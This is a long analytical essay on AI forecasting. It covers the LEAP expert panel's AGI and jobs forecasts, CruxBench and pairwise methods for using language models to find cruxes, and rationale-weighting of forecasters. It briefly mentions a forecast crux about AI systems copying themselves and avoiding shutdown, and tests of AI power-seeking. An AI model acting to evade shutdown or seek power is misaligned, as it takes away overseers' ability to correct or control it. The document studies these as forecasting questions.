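Two people may expect the same AI systems and still disagree about what those systems will do to the economy. On the white-collar jobs question, panelists disagreed about both AI's capabilities and its economic effects. Some doubted that AI would be good enough to replace many workers. Others thought it would make workers much more productive, but disagreed about whether companies would then hire fewer people or sell more and keep their existing staff.

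In a separate study, FRI and researchers at several universities surveyed 401 members of the public, 69 top economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with very good records between October 2025 and February 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). They used a variance decomposition to estimate how much of the disagreement is about AI progress and how much is about the economic effects of a given amount of progress.

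Suppose two economists forecast the change in white-collar jobs by 2030, and one predicts a 3.5% increase while the other predicts a 2.5% decrease.

| Source of the gap | Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Jobs if progress is rapid | Jobs if it isn't | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | First | 10% | −10% | +5% | +3.5% |
| | Second | 50% | −10% | +5% | −2.5% |
| Effects of progress | First | 30% | 0% | +5% | +3.5% |
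| | Second | 30% | −20% | +5% | −2.5% |

In the top half, the economists would agree once they knew how fast AI was advancing. In the bottom half, news of rapid progress would move their forecasts further apart, to 0% and −20%. To resolve that disagreement, they would need evidence about employment, such as what happened to jobs in the first companies to adopt AI widely. The published LEAP rationales on jobs contain both kinds of argument, but they can't show how much each contributes to the spread of forecasts, because panelists gave a single forecast that combined the two.

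### Do forecasters mean the same thing?

Some apparent disagreements about AI are really about definitions. The Millennium Prize question asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a problem. Forecasters who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful help, while those who gave low ones tended to count only a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI. The official rules were closer to the low forecasters' reading, since they required a majority of five mathematicians to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without it.

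In *Why They Disagree*, the December 2025 study of AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, the researchers used language models to split arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The same approach works for most of the Millennium Prize rationales:

- What counts as substantial help is a definitional question.
- Whether DeepMind was close to a solution is a factual one.
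- Whether AI that does well in mathematics competitions will go on to invent new concepts is a causal one.

Moral premises matter more in arguments about what to do than in forecasts like this one. Sorting premises by type also shows what might settle an argument, since clearer wording can resolve a dispute about definitions but not one about causes. Sorting them doesn't show how much each premise affects anyone's forecast, and people arguing on a podcast usually don't give probabilities for their premises.

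A forecaster can also be right about the outcome for the wrong reason. High forecasters most often cited DeepMind's work on one problem, the Navier–Stokes equations. If AI helped solve a different problem, low forecasters who thought such mathematics was far beyond AI would be wrong, but the solution wouldn't show that DeepMind had been close to solving Navier–Stokes.

Another reason some low forecasters doubted the dates of 2027 and 2030 was that nobody can receive the prize until at least two years after a solution is published. The survey closed on 15 September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025), so even a solution published that day couldn't have won the prize before September 2027. However, LEAP's rules require only a credible report of a solution from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, and not the award itself. If AI helps to solve a problem before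 the end of 2027 but the institute hasn't reported the solution by then, someone who gave a low probability for 2027 could score well despite having been wrong about AI. A reader would need the rationale to discover this.

Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways.

### The latest dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 that included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

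The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. For a person with exactly the median expert's forecasts, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

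The definition of AGI also matters. A footnote in the same post describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That requires more skill than the 90th percentile, but not success in every occupation. Leaders of AI companies use other definitions. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He didn't require most of an expert panel to agree, or set a limit on cost. These differences could explain several years of the gap with LEAP's median, but probably not more than twenty.

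The survey also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table gives the average level each group expected, counting only people who answered both times.

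| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The averages rose in all three groups, but about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. FRI's post doesn't explain these changes. It also can't show whether AGI dates moved, because the impact question was the first that LEAP had repeated.

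Asking the same forecasters the same question again over time could make their rationales much more useful. If someone raises their forecast and their new rationale mentions an advance in robotics they had thought unlikely, that is better evidence of a crux than a difference between two strangers' rationales. It still isn't proof, since people can change their minds for one reason and write down another.

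Panelists may soon have more to write about. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. By December 2026, models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so 2030 already looks late.

### Is a common reason a crux?

Even if high forecasters keep mentioning one reason and low forecasters keep mentioning another, those reasons may not explain the disagreement, because people tend to write down reasons that support their answer. Suppose everyone on the panel agrees that Waymo is growing quickly and that snow is a serious problem for driverless cars. If high forecasters mention only the growth and low forecasters mention only the snow, a summary will present these as the core of the disagreement, although nobody disagrees about either.

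Murphy and colleagues' method makes this more likely. They grouped the rationales by forecast and looked for differences between the groups, so any argument that supports a high forecast will tend to look like a cause of high forecasts.

Some reasons may also come from the survey itself. Before forecasting AI's share of drug sales, panelists read in the background notes that drugs take 10.5 years on average to get from the first trials to approval. They also read that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in the first phase of trials but only about as well as other drugs in the second. These points became some of the main reasons on both sides. They may have determined people's forecasts, or they may just have been the easiest things to write about.

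A reason that both sides mention can strongly affect their forecasts without explaining why they disagree. On the question about the general speed of AI progress, forecasters agreed most widely that robotics would be slow to improve. That probably lowered many forecasts, including those of people who expected rapid progress in everything else.

People also sometimes agree on a number for opposite reasons. In the late 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some panelists attributed high company valuations and the rapid building of data centres to a financial bubble. Others thought that better AI agents would let companies earn much more without hiring more people. A stock-market crash would probably affect these two groups' forecasts very differently. Anyone who looked for cruxes only between people with different forecasts would miss this disagreement.

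A better test is to ask people what they would forecast if a given reason turned out to be false, as FRI did with conditional forecasts in its adversarial collaboration. An easier first step would be to show each side the other's reasons and ask whether they accept them. If the low forecasters agree that Waymo is growing quickly, the two sides don't disagree about its growth so far, although they may disagree about its future growth. Murphy and colleagues present crux-finding as a task for later work, and their themes are best treated as a list of candidate cruxes.

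### Errors in summaries

Even when rationales are clear, summaries of them can mislead. In February 2026, FRI published the results of a LEAP question about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

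Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that this left out what the superforecasters had written. Many respondents who gave early dates also thought the milestone wouldn't mean much. The human score to beat came from a single exercise in 2024, many of the questions were about data-heavy subjects such as weather and sports, and developers could enter many AI systems until one of them got lucky. An early date could therefore reflect either confidence in AI or doubts about the test.

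The complaint about the word "bullish" is fair, but the same passage of FRI's post did mention that the significance of the achievement was debated. Good Judgment also sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in how people compare them with AI. Even so, the example shows that readers can't tell from a date what a forecaster thinks of a milestone, though in this case they could learn it from the rationales.

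A more serious error affected one of LEAP's best-known results. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. FRI first reported the answers as probabilities, saying that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

But a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one forecaster sees a 23% chance of advances so dramatic that the whole panel will call them rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. On average, this forecaster expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". A second forecaster is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to see it as rapid. Both could answer 23%, although the second sees almost no chance that "rapid" will be the most popular choice.

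The original wording also left out that panelists were choosing the best match from only three descriptions. Even the slow description included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher with occasional help. Someone who expected AI to stall completely would have had to put most of the votes on "slow".

Readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out both problems, and FRI corrected the post and the paper. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. There had been a warning in the rationales, where one panelist explained their answer by giving AGI a roughly 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. That panelist seems to have read the question as asking for a probability, and others may have too, so it is unclear what the 23% means even after the correction. An automatically generated summary in the post's comments still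 describes it as a 23% chance.

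## Can language models find the cruxes?

FRI got good candidate cruxes by interviewing experts, but each interview took about an hour, and its expert panel writes far more rationales than people can compare by hand. Language models could help by naming cruxes before anyone has written a forecast or by extracting them from existing forecasts. In a test on prediction markets, the best models' cruxes were only slightly more informative than a randomly chosen moment. Comparing finished forecasts turns up many cruxes that models don't name in advance, but the study that showed this used only model-written forecasts.

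### Naming cruxes in advance

Dai and colleagues built CruxBench to measure how well models name cruxes. They used 293 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The price of a bet works as a forecast, because traders who pay 24 cents for a chance to win a dollar are treating the event as about 24% likely. The researchers left out sports, cryptocurrency and weather, as well as markets with little trading. All the questions had resolved by March 2026, so the results cover short-range events, not AI in 2050 or 2100.

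Eight models each received the same question and up to ten news articles from before a chosen period, usually 30 days long. Without searching the web, each model then had to write one crux that would resolve within that period. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, later searched the news to determine how and when each crux had resolved. The researchers checked a sample of about 20 cruxes per model by hand and agreed with Sonnet's answer and date 92.6% of the time. A crux that Sonnet couldn't resolve scored zero, so models gained nothing by being vague.

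The score measures how far the market moved when the crux resolved, using the KL divergence between the average price over the 24 hours before and the average over the 24 hours after. A model's final score is the average over all 293 questions.

### Why prices can't value a single crux

A crux's value of information (VOI) is how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the larger question, averaged over both possible answers. A market shows how the price moved after one answer, but not how it would have moved after the other or how likely traders thought each answer was.

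Suppose a market behaved like the concerned participant in the earlier example, who started at 25% and gave the crux a 20% chance. The KL divergence was 0.178 bits if the crux happened and 0.008 bits if it didn't, for a VOI of 0.042. Watching this market would give either 0.178 or 0.008, both far from the VOI. But over 100 cruxes like this one, about 20 would score 0.178 and 80 would score 0.008, for an average of about 0.042.

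The same argument works when the cruxes differ. Each crux's score is right on average, so the mean of many scores is a fair estimate of the mean VOI.

This requires prices that don't drift predictably after a crux resolves. If a price of 30% usually rose to 35%, the scores would be wrong even on average. Dai and colleagues checked this by sorting 2,088 resolved cruxes into ten groups by price. In every group, the average price after resolution was within about one percentage point of the average before.

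The method also assumes that the crux moved the price, which is harder to defend because other news arrives on the same days. The researchers therefore measured the market's ordinary movement as a baseline, by calculating the average score a crux would get if it resolved at a random hour in the same period. They also used hindsight to find the highest score possible at any hour.

### How well did the models do?

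| Source of the crux | Average score in bits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
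| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers didn't correct for testing eight models. The differences are also small in practice. For a market at 50%, a score of 0.016 bits corresponds to a move to about 57%, and 0.007 bits to a move to about 55%.

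The best model achieved about an eighth of the hindsight maximum. No model could be expected to reach that maximum, because the largest price move in a month may come from noise or from an event nobody foresaw.

A few dramatic events have a large effect on the scores. In November 2025 the South Korean pop group NewJeans announced its return after a year-long contract dispute. Four models had named cruxes that resolved with the announcement, and each scored 0.50 bits. Over 293 questions, that adds 0.0017 bits to a model's average score, about a sixth of the average for Llama 3.1 8B.

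The ranking also depends on the formula. The fall in entropy also equals the VOI on average, so it can be used instead of the KL divergence. It is usually noisier, because it gives a negative score to any news that makes traders less certain. When a price falls from 90% to 50%, the entropy formula gives −0.53 bits and the KL divergence gives 0.74. With the entropy formula, Claude Opus 4.6 stays in first place, but GPT-5.4 falls from third to sixth and GPT-3.5 Turbo rises from last to fourth. Both formulas are valid ways to estimate the same quantity, so rankings this different show that 293 questions are too few to rank the models precisely.

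The scores probably also undervalue cruxes that resolve "no" because the event hasn't happened by the deadline, as about 64% of them did. Traders can see a deadline coming, so they adjust gradually and the price hardly moves on the last day. For example, most of the expected convergence from FRI's best crux, about whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, comes from a "no" at the end of 2030. Traders would probably adjust to that outcome over several years, so a CruxBench score from the final two days would leave out nearly all of the price movement.

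### Do better models name better cruxes?

Despite the noise, more capable models tended to score higher. The scores correlated at .90 with the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. They also correlated at .76 with the accuracy (Brier score) of each model's own forecasts on the same questions. Both correlations come from only eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to some of the best models of early 2026. They are good evidence that a large gap in ability matters, but weak evidence about two models of similar ability.

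Newer models now exist, and the correlation suggests that they would do better. Testing them would require new questions, because they might have learned the answers to the existing ones in training. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem with the models they tested by choosing periods after 1 September 2025.

A high score is only useful if the crux also helps someone forecast. The researchers tested this by having three smaller models forecast the market questions with and without one crux and its eventual answer. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. When comparing an event that happened with one that didn't, they also gave the higher probability to the one that happened 73% of the time, up from 69%.

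Cruxes from models with higher CruxBench scores generally helped more, with a correlation of .65 for the Brier score. GPT-5.4's cruxes were an exception and helped only a little. Many of its highest-scoring cruxes were about announcements or statements of intent, which can move a market without revealing much about the outcome.

This test shows how much it helps to know a crux's answer, which no forecaster would have known at the time. Almost any relevant fact from the following month might help, and knowing the answers to cruxes from all eight models, even GPT-3.5 Turbo, improved the Brier score. In practice, a forecaster with a good crux knows what to watch for but still has to wait for the answer.

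Cruxes can also be checked without market prices. If a model's cruxes are informative, their answers should correlate with the answers to the larger questions. Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes resolved "yes" 44% of the time when the larger question did too, and 32% when it didn't. The other two leading models had similar gaps, but none of the three gaps was statistically significant. For all eight models together, the gap was only three percentage points. This check can understate how informative the cruxes are, because a "yes" to a good crux can make a "yes" to the larger question less likely, and such cruxes reduce the gap.

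### How wording changes the score

One Polymarket question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by 31 December. The models had to name cruxes that would resolve between 21 October and 20 November.

| Crux | What happened | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Will police identify or arrest a suspect? (Claude Opus 4.6) | Announced on 25 October | 0.135 |
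| Will a suspect be arrested and charged? (DeepSeek V3.1) | Charges came four days later | 0.002 |
| Will any of the jewels be recovered? (Llama 3.1 8B) | Not by the deadline | 0.0002 |

When the authorities announced the arrest of two suspects, the price rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's crux resolved at that moment. DeepSeek's was almost the same question, but it didn't resolve until charges were filed, when traders already knew about the arrests.

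Dai and colleagues conclude that a model must choose the right resolution criteria as well as the right event, which is true if the aim is to learn something as early as possible. But the example exaggerates how much worse DeepSeek's crux was. A forecaster given a reliable answer to either question on 21 October would have learned much the same thing. DeepSeek's crux scored badly because the method counts only information that was still new when the crux resolved.

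Many models wrote similar cruxes for the same question, but when two very similar cruxes both included a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84% of the time. In about a quarter of very similar pairs, one crux resolved "yes" and the other "no". Anyone using a model to write cruxes about AI should therefore check the threshold and deadline carefully, since "AI causes a major accident" could mean ten deaths or ten thousand.

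### Extracting cruxes from finished forecasts

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) starts from the forecasts instead. It defines a crux as a question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed their conclusions. A model run thirty times on the same question will give somewhat different reasons each time, and comparing the answers shows which assumptions vary.

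A model compares two finished forecasts at a time and lists the factual premises on which they differ. It must write each premise as a neutral yes-or-no question about something people can verify, and the question can't simply restate the conclusion. The researchers compare every pair, including pairs with the same conclusion. For example, two forecasts can both predict that Iowa State will win a basketball game, even though only one predicts that the team will lose the ball often.

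Nine forecasts make 36 pairs, which produced about 160 cruxes per basketball game, many of them paraphrases. To group them, the researchers used a reranker, a model that scores how well two pieces of text match. They counted two cruxes as the same if answering one would necessarily answer the other. Grouping reduced the cruxes to about 28 per game. The researchers estimate that using a language model to judge each pair of cruxes would have taken 86 times as much computing power.

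They tested this on two sets of questions:

- For 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, a small OpenAI model wrote 30 forecasts each (29 for one event). Every forecast used its own web searches.
- For 59 games in a US college basketball tournament, a similar model wrote nine forecasts each. These all drew on the same set of scouting reports, three per team, but each forecast used only one report on each team.

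The models made all the forecasts in February and March 2026, before the outcomes were known. The researchers then compared the cruxes from many forecasts with two alternatives that take less compute: cruxes a model named in advance, and cruxes a model extracted from a single forecast.

### What counts as a match?

To compare two lists, the researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each, mixed them together and grouped the paraphrases. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

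The overlap alone is hard to interpret. A crux with no paraphrase forms a group of one, which can't contain cruxes from both lists, so even two equally good lists may have a low overlap. The researchers therefore kept the groups fixed, randomly shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, and used the average overlap over many shuffles as the baseline. With 25 cruxes from each list, for instance, a group of two would contain one from each about 51% of the time after shuffling.

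| Cruxes compared with those from many forecasts | Questions | Overlap | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Named in advance | Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| From a single forecast | Basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| From a single forecast | Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

Cruxes named in advance matched less often than the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus events. Reber and colleagues correctly describe this as doing worse than a random shuffle. The shuffle shows how often the two lists would be expected to match if they came from the same source, so a score far below that baseline means that the lists are about different things. A list of irrelevant questions would also score far below it, so the result doesn't mean that random questions would have done better.

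For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux the model named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive, whereas one from the finished forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

Part of this difference is in how specific the cruxes are, but vague wording doesn't fully explain it. About 91% of the extracted basketball cruxes stated a particular value, compared with 32% of those named in advance. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes in advance, that share rose to 97%, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. The overlap's gap below the baseline shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points only because the baseline fell.

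Missing information may explain some of the Metaculus result. The model that named cruxes in advance had only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. For example, several forecasts on whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy discussed the recent bankruptcy of Spirit, a rival airline. The model could have named Spirit's bankruptcy in advance only if it had learned about it in training. Missing information can't explain the basketball result, because the model had all the scouting reports.

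A single forecast was a better source of cruxes, but it still missed many. In basketball, it covered only 29% of the cruxes from many forecasts, compared with a baseline of 38%. On Metaculus it did about as well as the baseline, but a difference would be hard to detect with 15 events and only a few large groups in each.

### How far can these results be trusted?

The direction of the main result seems solid, since it held for three other families of models and under stricter and looser definitions of a match. The size of the result doesn't seem solid. Having the model name the Metaculus cruxes a second time changed the gap by about ten percentage points, and using a different model to extract the basketball cruxes changed the basketball gap by about eleven.

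The matching is also uncertain. The researchers chose the reranker's instructions by comparing its output on 2,000 pairs of cruxes with another language model's, not with people's judgments. The other model labelled only 34 pairs as matches, and only three of those paired a crux named in advance with an extracted one. Matches of that kind determine the result, and three are far too few to show how well the reranker recognises them.

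A more important limitation is that every crux counts equally. Iowa State's 23 turnovers might have changed the forecast by ten percentage points or not at all. Some extracted cruxes may not be real disagreements, because one forecast may have used a scouting report that gave the turnover figure while the other used one that left it out. Reber and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest weighting each crux by its VOI in future work.

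The two studies don't contradict each other, because they count different things as cruxes. In CruxBench, a crux scores well if it moves a market, even if every forecast made the same assumption about it. The pairwise method finds only assumptions that differ between forecasts. If all thirty forecasts assumed that Frontier had enough cash, the method wouldn't identify its cash position as a crux, even though news that the money had run out would change every forecast. Naming cruxes in advance is therefore still useful for finding assumptions that all the forecasts share.

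Both studies also used models that are no longer the newest. GPT-5.4 nano, which identified most of the basketball cruxes in advance, was small even for early 2026. A stronger model might better predict where its forecasts will disagree, but its forecasts might also differ in subtler ways.

### Using the method on human rationales

The pairwise method doesn't require the forecasts to come from a model. FRI could run it on the rationales from its expert panel. The published analysis of those rationales compares the themes of high and low forecasts. A pairwise comparison would also record which two people disagreed and which side each took, so FRI could ask them about the disagreement.

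The method would probably work less well on people's forecasts, because their rationales are usually only a few sentences long, whereas the model forecasts weighed the evidence on several factors. If one expert mentions only the growth of driverless taxis and another mentions only the problem of snow, a model could list both as cruxes even though the experts agree on both. The basketball forecasts had the same problem when they were based on different scouting reports.

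Experts also disagree for different reasons than repeated forecasts by one model do. The model's forecasts vary by chance and with the web pages it finds. Experts also have different training and long-held beliefs, which they may not write down. A method that works well on one model's forecasts could therefore miss much of the disagreement among experts.

Researchers would also need to compare many rationales. In basketball, any five of the nine forecasts gave about 61% of the distinct cruxes on average, and the number of distinct cruxes was still rising at nine. If people's reasons vary at least as much, reading a handful of rationales would miss many of the cruxes. Comparing every pair in a panel of 339 experts would take 57,291 comparisons per question. Researchers could reduce that to 144 by comparing a dozen high forecasts with a dozen low ones. This would miss people who agree on a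 number for opposite reasons, so it would be worth adding some pairs with similar forecasts.

The result would still be a list of candidate cruxes, and the researchers would have to ask both experts for the probabilities needed to value each one. A model could prepare the questions, but if it also made up the answers, the values would be based on the model's probabilities instead of the experts'.

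### Helping opponents design a test

Language models can also help people who already know that they disagree. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models in a dispute between two groups of psychologists. People tend to overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a picture of a crowd. The groups disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the minority in the picture is also a minority where the viewer lives. The dispute had already led to a published exchange, which includes Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin's *Reply To Gayet Et Al* (2022).

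The models extracted and organised each side's claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments. The scientists then improved the designs, preregistered their plans and ran two experiments. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants generally overestimated how common the minority faces were, and more so when the faces belonged to a minority in their own community. After the two sides saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

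This outcome is more encouraging than those of FRI's projects on AI risk, where the two sides stayed far apart. But it is weak evidence that the AI helped, because Mellers and colleagues didn't compare the project with an adversarial collaboration without AI. The groups' confidence converged after they saw new data, which might have had the same effect if people had designed the experiments alone. Mellers and colleagues present the project as an illustration, and suggest that a model can make such projects easier to start and can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer.

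*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a system that gives language models a much larger role. The models represent the competing theories, write them as programs and choose experiments based on how much information they should provide. The researchers tried the system in a simulation with three classic theories of how people sort things into categories. Simulations make it easy to test whether a system chooses informative experiments, but they can't show whether a scientist who has defended a theory for years would accept the result.

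Forecasters who disagree about AI could use models in the same way to list their claims and draft possible tests. Getting results would be harder for them than for the psychologists, who could run an experiment on the exact point in dispute. People who disagree about catastrophe by 2100 have to settle for indirect evidence. Some of that evidence could come from experiments, such as tests of whether current AI systems seek power when they have very different goals, provided both sides say beforehand how each result would change their forecasts.

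## Should AI predictions be weighted by their rationales?

No published study has scored the rationales behind forecasts about AI and checked the scores against what happened. The evidence that rationales can identify accurate forecasters comes mostly from geopolitics, so anyone who weights AI timelines by their rationales assumes that the same signs of good judgment indicate accuracy on a very different subject.

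Karvetski and colleagues call the use of EQMs in other domains an open question and suggest revising the list of patterns for each new domain. They are also preparing a second paper, in which they use language models to search for new patterns. This work might produce better markers, but it doesn't test them on AI questions.

LEAP, the expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is the obvious place for such a test because it has long rationales and many questions that resolve within a year or two. Panelists also disagree enough for their scores to differ. On the test of very hard programming problems, for example, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a best AI score of at least 60% by the end of 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. FRI wrote that it looked forward to learning who was most accurate on such questions and what those people believe about other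 topics. FRI plans to run the surveys through 2028.

The choice of scorer may also matter more on AI questions, because a scorer that can't tell a likely AI advance from an unlikely one has to judge a rationale mostly by its form. GPT-4o, which scored the EQMs, seems to have had a poor sense of where AI research was going. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o and human participants the same evidence about 100 AI-related advances. The people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%, barely better than chance. Many of the events had already happened, and although participants had to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered the results. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o.

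### The XPT's first results

The best evidence on who forecasts AI well comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the XPT. In September 2025, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants' probabilities, but not their rationales, on the 38 questions that had resolved by then.

Four of the results concerned AI. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test with long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

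| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because better language models helped to produce all of them. It is therefore safer to treat them as one piece of evidence that favours the experts by about 3 to 1 than to multiply the ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

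The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants differed from the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters because they were more optimistic. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

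A model that learned rationale weights only from the four AI results would reward whatever optimists about technology tend to write, while one that learned only from the two climate results would penalise the same things. Neither model would have learned much about good reasoning. A useful training set needs questions on which progress was slower than people expected as well as questions on which it was faster.

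The XPT also supports starting with the unweighted median. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups.

### Did accurate forecasters have different views on long-range risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

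A simple formula shows why this matters for weighting. If each forecast p has a weight w, then:

Weighted mean − plain mean = (covariance of w and p) / (average w)

Weighting forecasters changes the mean forecast only if those with high weights tend to give different forecasts from those with low weights. In the XPT, weighting forecasters in proportion to their short-range accuracy would probably have left the average estimate of long-range risk almost unchanged.

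A rationale score that measured the same kind of accuracy should also leave the estimate almost unchanged. If a score changed the estimate a lot, it might reflect skill that the short-range questions didn't measure, but it might also be biased towards one side's way of arguing.

This is still limited evidence, because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI and all resolved within about three years. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

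### Do the markers favour slow-progress forecasts?

People who expect slow AI progress often argue from the history of other technologies, while people who expect fast progress often argue from the details of current AI. If EQMs reward base rates and penalise the inside view, they could rank people who expect slow progress higher even when those people are wrong.

The published weights support only part of this worry. Statistical Reasoning has almost no weight, and Inside View lowers scores only in the model for forecasters. Three other patterns with negative weights could also count against arguments about how AI will develop:

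| Pattern | What GPT-4o looks for | Weight for forecasters | Weight for single forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside View | Discusses only the case at hand | −0.027 | 0 |
| Abstract Reasoning | Deals with "why" or with distant matters | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| Causal Reasoning | Names a driver that will affect the outcome | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| Speculative Terms | Uses words like "could" and "might" | −0.008 | −0.007 |
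| Total | | −0.055 | −0.013 |

If a forecaster's rationales are one standard deviation above average on all four patterns, their score as a forecaster falls by 0.055. That is roughly the gap in accuracy between neighbouring groups in the middle of the nine that Karvetski and colleagues formed. The four patterns could therefore move a typical forecaster down by about one group, which is a meaningful change but too small to exclude a whole camp.

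Nobody has measured whether the fast-progress camp scores higher on these patterns. The argument that AI will speed up its own development and the argument that chips and training data will run out are both causal, specific to this case and probably worded with "could". Any forecast about 2050 also concerns the distant future, whichever side it supports.

The outside view can favour slow or fast AI progress, depending on the comparison class. Many past technologies took decades to spread, but models mastered many past AI benchmarks much sooner than people expected. GPT-4o would count either comparison as a use of past data. Karvetski and colleagues had also predicted that forecasters who start from a baseline and adjust it upwards would be less accurate, but those forecasters were slightly more accurate (r = .15).

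The Clustering Illusion pattern has no weight in either of the current models, but it could cause trouble if someone fitted new weights. It covers treating a few recent events as part of a larger trend, or judging a trend by looking at a graph. Many arguments about AI benchmarks fit that description, including some that turned out to be right.

The questions the researchers used to fit the weights may introduce a less visible bias. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that when most questions have the same answer, a constant forecast can score well. If 10% of questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 10% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions. The model may therefore give weight to the kind of rationale written by forecasters who habitually predict "no". Such rationales would deserve less weight on AI questions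 where "yes" is more common.

### Base rates on AI questions so far

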